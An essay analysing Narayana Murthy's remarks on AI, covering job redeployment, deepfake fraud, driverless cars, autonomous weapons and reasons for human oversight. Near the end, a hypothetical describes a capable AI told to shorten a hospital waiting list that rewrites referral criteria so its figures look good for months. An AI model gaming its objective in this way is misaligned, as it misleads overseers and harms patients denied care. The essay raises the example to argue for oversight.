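Companies could easily produce the redeployment figure, but it would be hard to interpret on its own. If a company reports that it moved 4,000 people to new roles, that could be nearly everyone whose work AI took over, or one in five of them. Readers would need to know how many people lost their old work. They would also need to know what happened to the pay of those who moved, since "higher-value work" has no agreed meaning.

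A large software company can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If it has 300,000 employees and 12% leave in a year, it loses 36,000 people by not replacing them, and its redeployment record still looks perfect. This hurts the graduates it would otherwise have hired. Murthy asks companies to keep recruiting graduates, but neither report of the lecture mentions him asking them to publish hiring figures.

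It is also unclear how long the duty lasts. *Leader's Talk with Narayana Murthy* (2026), the transcript of his February talk at the University of Delhi, describes how Infosys treated people whose performance fell more than one standard deviation below the average. That would be about one employee in six if performance followed a bell curve. Infosys gave them six months of counselling and help, then dismissed those who did not improve, because the interests of the company as a community came before any individual's. A tester who loses her work to AI and then struggles as a systems designer could come under both policies within a year.

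Murthy has long relied on disclosure. He chaired the committee on corporate governance that reported to India's securities regulator in February 2003, soon after Enron and other accounting scandals. The committee recommended that companies disclose more about their risks and about deals with their own directors or the directors' relatives. Under its proposals, the board's audit committee would also be responsible for reviewing those deals, and an employee who saw something improper could go to the audit committee without telling a supervisor first.

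Murthy's 2026 proposal, as reported, calls for companies to publish redeployment figures but not for anyone to check them. A board could easily add that check by having its audit committee review the figures and hear complaints from employees whose "higher-value" roles turned out to involve no work.

### War, fraud and "unsupervised learning"

Apart from its effects on employment, most of the dangers of AI that Murthy has talked about come from people using it for bad ends. In November 2023 he said that he did not see AI tools as dangerous to humanity, except when used to attack another country or in combination with a nuclear bomb. Storyboard18, which reported the remarks, also lists deepfakes (fake video or audio of real people, made with AI) among the dangers he admitted, though it paraphrases him on this point.

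Four weeks later, Murthy himself warned the public about fake news items in which he seemed to endorse automated trading apps with names like British Bitcoin Profit, according to The Week's *Infosys founder Narayana Murthy becomes the latest victim of deepfake* (2023). Such frauds continued. Outlook Money reports that a 59-year-old man in Pune lost ₹43 lakh (about $50,000) between February and May 2025 to a deepfake of Murthy and his wife recommending a share-trading platform.

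Murthy proposed a remedy in March 2024 to the information scientist Shalini Urs, in *AI and India's IT Odyssey*. He said social media platforms should check who people are before letting them post, as banks do with new customers, and could perhaps use Aadhaar, India's national identity number. This would help the police trace whoever posted such a video, unless the fraudster had hijacked or rented a verified account. It would also remove anonymity for people with good reasons for wanting it, such as an employee exposing an employer. And it puts most of the responsibility on the person who posts, although a platform that sells advertising space to a fraudster profits from the fraud and could have checked the advertisement first. Murthy did want the government to tighten its rules for platforms, but the identity check was the only specific rule he gave.

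Murthy had less faith in law as a defense against violent misuse. He told Urs that terrorists ignore regulations, so intelligence agencies such as India's RAW and the American CIA should work together to keep AI from them. Fraudsters ignore the law too, yet he wanted rules to deal with fraud. In both cases, the law can regulate companies that do obey it, such as the platform carrying a fake video or the developer whose model a terrorist would need.

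In the same interview Murthy went further than he had in November. When Urs asked about AI as a threat to human existence, he replied that experts in the sciences, including social science and philosophy, should set "optimal boundary conditions" for "self-learning and unsupervised algorithms". Otherwise the algorithms might make decisions that endangered humanity. Even if the algorithms learned something new, he said, humans must "have the final say". The danger he described does not depend on anyone misusing the system.

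This helps to explain a puzzling remark he made in Kolkata on 15 December 2024, at the centenary of the Indian Chamber of Commerce. The chamber's president asked him whether India should embrace AI or approach it with caution. Telecom Live's *Narayana Murthy bats for tech, cautions against ‘unsupervised learning’* uses the phrase "unsupervised learning" in its headline and opening sentence but doesn't explain it. Upstox's *Narayana Murthy bats for AI, calls technology great leveller* (2024), which carries the news agency PTI's account, omits the caution and quotes him as saying that there are areas "where we cannot do without AI".

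In Kolkata, Murthy was more likely warning against systems that act without supervision than against unsupervised learning in the literal sense, which is a way of training models on unlabelled data. A year earlier he had told Joshi that unsupervised algorithms were one of the ways to "leverage the power of AI", so a warning against them would be odd. Both with Urs and at TiEcon, he also connected such algorithms with machines that make decisions. This reading remains a guess without a fuller record of what he said.

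The difference between unsupervised learning and unsupervised decisions would matter to anyone drafting a rule. Suppose a bank uses supervised learning to train a model on past loans marked as repaid or defaulted, then lets it refuse applicants without any employee looking at the case. A ban on unsupervised learning would allow this system but outlaw a harmless program that groups shoppers by what they buy.

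In his published remarks, Murthy does not propose who should pay when an AI system does harm. He knows the problem exists, since he reminded Urs that expert systems, earlier programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, met resistance in healthcare because of worries about liability. The closest he has come to a rule limiting AI's autonomy is his remarks about "boundary conditions" and the "final say", and he left experts to decide where the boundaries should lie.

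Setting boundaries for a machine can conflict with giving a person the final say. A boundary that engineers set in advance, such as a top speed for a driverless car, lets the machine act alone within that limit. A final say could mean that a person approves every action, or only that a person can stop the machine.

### Cars, surgery and weapons

Murthy can't want a person to approve every action AI takes, because he welcomes driverless cars. He told the students in Delhi that he would be very happy to see such cars in India, where drivers honk unnecessarily. A car at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 33 metres in two seconds, so a passenger who took that long to approve an emergency stop would often approve it too late. In 2023 he praised AI in power plants for cutting reaction times, and that benefit would disappear if an operator had to approve each adjustment. In Kolkata he recommended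 AI for hazardous work, where the purpose is to remove the human operator.

Surgery is less clear. Remote surgery, which Murthy called "fantastic", still leaves every cut to a surgeon, but "precision surgery" could mean a system that plans and makes some cuts itself. Such a system would be closer to the driverless car, although the patient has agreed to the operation and can ask beforehand who will be responsible.

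It can be hard to say who should answer for an AI's mistake. Rahul De' and Sai Dattathrani, in IIM Bangalore's *The Problem of Responsibility Assignment in AI*, mention a hospital whose AI software graded sick patients as healthy. Companies and independent programmers write the basic tools for such software, another firm chooses the data and trains the model, and the hospital decides which staff will use it and how. Any of them might have caused the mistake, and some had more choice than others about what they did.

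The law can avoid part of this difficulty by deciding in advance who is responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company responsible for how a self-driving car drives, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. An injured pedestrian then doesn't have to find out which line of code or training example was at fault. Murthy could support a rule like this without contradicting anything he has said in favour of driverless cars.

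Murthy's remarks about war suggest that he would object to a weapon that selects its own targets, but his usual argument about ability gives him no lasting reason to. If AI may drive once it drives better than people, it may also choose targets once it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers in telling fighters from civilians. The severity of the harm doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since cars also kill.

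Purpose is a better way to distinguish driverless cars from weapons, because a car that kills a pedestrian has malfunctioned or failed in some other way, while a weapon that kills the person it selected has worked as intended. It is reasonable to insist that a person decide on that death and be accountable for it. This kind of principle would allow driverless cars, robots in reactors and most surgery. It would also allow the warship guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, which have existed for decades, because they aim at objects. It would be harder to apply if the incoming object were an aircraft with a pilot.

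The principle fits what Murthy said in 2023, when he worried about attacks on other nations, but he has not stated it himself. Governments have not settled on a principle either. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft them, but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

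### Why should people stay in charge?

Murthy's main reason for leaving decisions to people is that they are more able. In Delhi he said that AI would not diminish the power of the human mind, which "will continue to be the boss", and that people would never lose the ability to think creatively. That may well be true, but machines could still think more creatively than people. And if people should decide because they decide better, then by the same reasoning a machine should decide wherever it decides better. In his answer to Urs, Murthy hints at a different reason, that an algorithm might learn something dangerous, but he has not developed it.

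Swaminathan J, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, bases his argument on accountability. In a lecture on 11 April 2026, published as Swaminathan (2026), in *AI in finance*, he told students that a bank "cannot outsource responsibility to an algorithm, a vendor or a platform". He said that a customer who is refused credit deserves a clear reason, and that "the machine decided" is no defence. He expects AI to find good borrowers whom traditional methods miss, such as small businesses with little credit history, and does not claim that loan officers judge better than AI.

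Murthy's argument would still hold if the AI judged applicants better than every loan officer in India. Suppose a shopkeeper can't get a loan because the bank's records have mixed her up with someone who defaulted. Even if the model is right about the other 99 applicants in every hundred, she needs someone who can explain the refusal, correct the record and compensate her if the bank was careless.

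But accountability does not require a person to make each decision. The bank could let the model decide every application and still answer for the results. Requiring a human signature can make things worse if an employee has to approve hundreds of refusals a day and then takes the blame for a mistake that nobody could have caught. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

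In September 2026 N. V. Anjaria, a judge of India's Supreme Court, took a firmer position, saying that AI can find patterns across hundreds of cases but cannot decide what should be done in an individual one. Prokerala's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026) does not report his reason. He may have meant that AI isn't good enough at judging particular cases, in which case his view has the same weakness as Murthy's. But if he meant that only a judge has the authority to decide, and must give reasons that a higher court can review, better software would not change his conclusion. At the same event Sunita Agarwal, the chief justice of the Gujarat High Court, asked for clear rules on which tasks must remain with human judgement.

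Anthropic gives a different reason for keeping people in control of its own models. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, says that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. It therefore asks Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, and by safety it means not undermining appropriate human oversight.

This reason gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the system optimizes only for the list's length. A crude system might delete patients from the list, and staff would notice within days. A more capable one might rewrite the referral criteria so that fewer people qualified, and the figures could look excellent for months.

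Once AI is the better judge, human oversight will lead to some mistakes, because people will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. People gain nothing by accepting those mistakes if ability is all that matters, but oversight helps protect them if the system may have flawed aims. Anthropic ties the priority it gives oversight to the present phase of AI development, so people might need to accept fewer such mistakes if researchers found a reliable way to check a model's values. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham of the United Kingdom called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, with no allowance for such a change. In the speech, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction.

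Murthy could draw a reason that does not depend on ability from his 2003 report, which described a company's managers as trustees for its shareholders. Managers nearly always know far more about the business than shareholders do, but they have to account to the shareholders, who can vote to replace the board. In Delhi he traced this way of thinking to his headmaster in Mysore, who measured out salt very carefully for a chemistry experiment because it belonged to the whole school. When a pupil laughed at him, the headmaster offered the pupil a jar of salt from his own supply for free. Knowing more chemistry than anyone in the class did not make the headmaster the owner of the school's salt.

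The comparison with managers has two limits. A manager who cheats can lose his job, his fortune or his freedom. These threats don't work the same way on an AI system, so a person or company has to answer for what the system does. Shareholders also depend on auditors who understand the accounts about as well as the managers do. People overseeing an AI system more capable than any of them would have no such auditors, unless they trusted other AI systems to do the job.
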